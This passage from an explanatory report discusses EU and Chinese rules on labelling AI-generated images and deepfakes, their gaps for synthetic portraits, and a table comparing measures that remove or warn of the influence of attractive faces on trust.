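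The EU's AI Act requires providers of image generators to mark the output in a form that software can detect. It also requires those who use AI to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. As adopted in 2024, the Act set both duties to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission later proposed more time for generators already on the market, so some older tools may not have to add marks yet. China has required both visible labels and hidden marks since September 2025.

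The European rules only partly cover synthetic portraits. A machine-readable mark doesn't warn anyone unless a platform checks for it and displays the result. The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles existing people, places or events, so it is unclear whether users must disclose that a portrait of someone who doesn't exist is synthetic. The duty to disclose doesn't apply to personal, non-professional use, and the marking duty exempts standard editing, which may include some beauty filters. A fraudster can ignore the law or use a stolen photograph of an attractive stranger, which has no AI-generated content to mark.

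### Removing the influence of looks or warning of it

The remedies differ most in whether they weaken the influence of a face or leave people to allow for it themselves.

| Measure | Effect on the influence of looks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the photograph | Removes it while the face stays hidden | Follows from the measure itself |
| Correct a preference model's scores | Removes most of it within one generator's pictures | Direct test on attractiveness |
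| Ask raters about fidelity | Reduces it slightly | Direct test on attractiveness |
| Adjust how a VLM chooses words | May reduce it | Tests on gender |
| Tell a VLM to ignore looks | Probably reduces it slightly | Tests on gender |
| Allow "cannot tell" | Keeps it out of some answers | Tests on other biases |
| Label a face as artificial | Warns, and lowers trust in attractive and plain faces alike | Direct test on real faces |
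| Train people to spot fakes | Warns those who learn to spot them | Tests of detection, not trust |
| Add watermarks or provenance records | Warns if a platform displays them | No trust experiment cited here |

Employers and lenders can choose the first measure because their decisions rarely require a face, but a social network can't, so it has to rely on warning labels. A label that lowered trust in StyleGAN2 faces by 0.34 points would cancel their average lead over photographs. But an attractive labeled face would still look more trustworthy than a plain labeled one, and a stolen photograph of an attractive person would carry no label.
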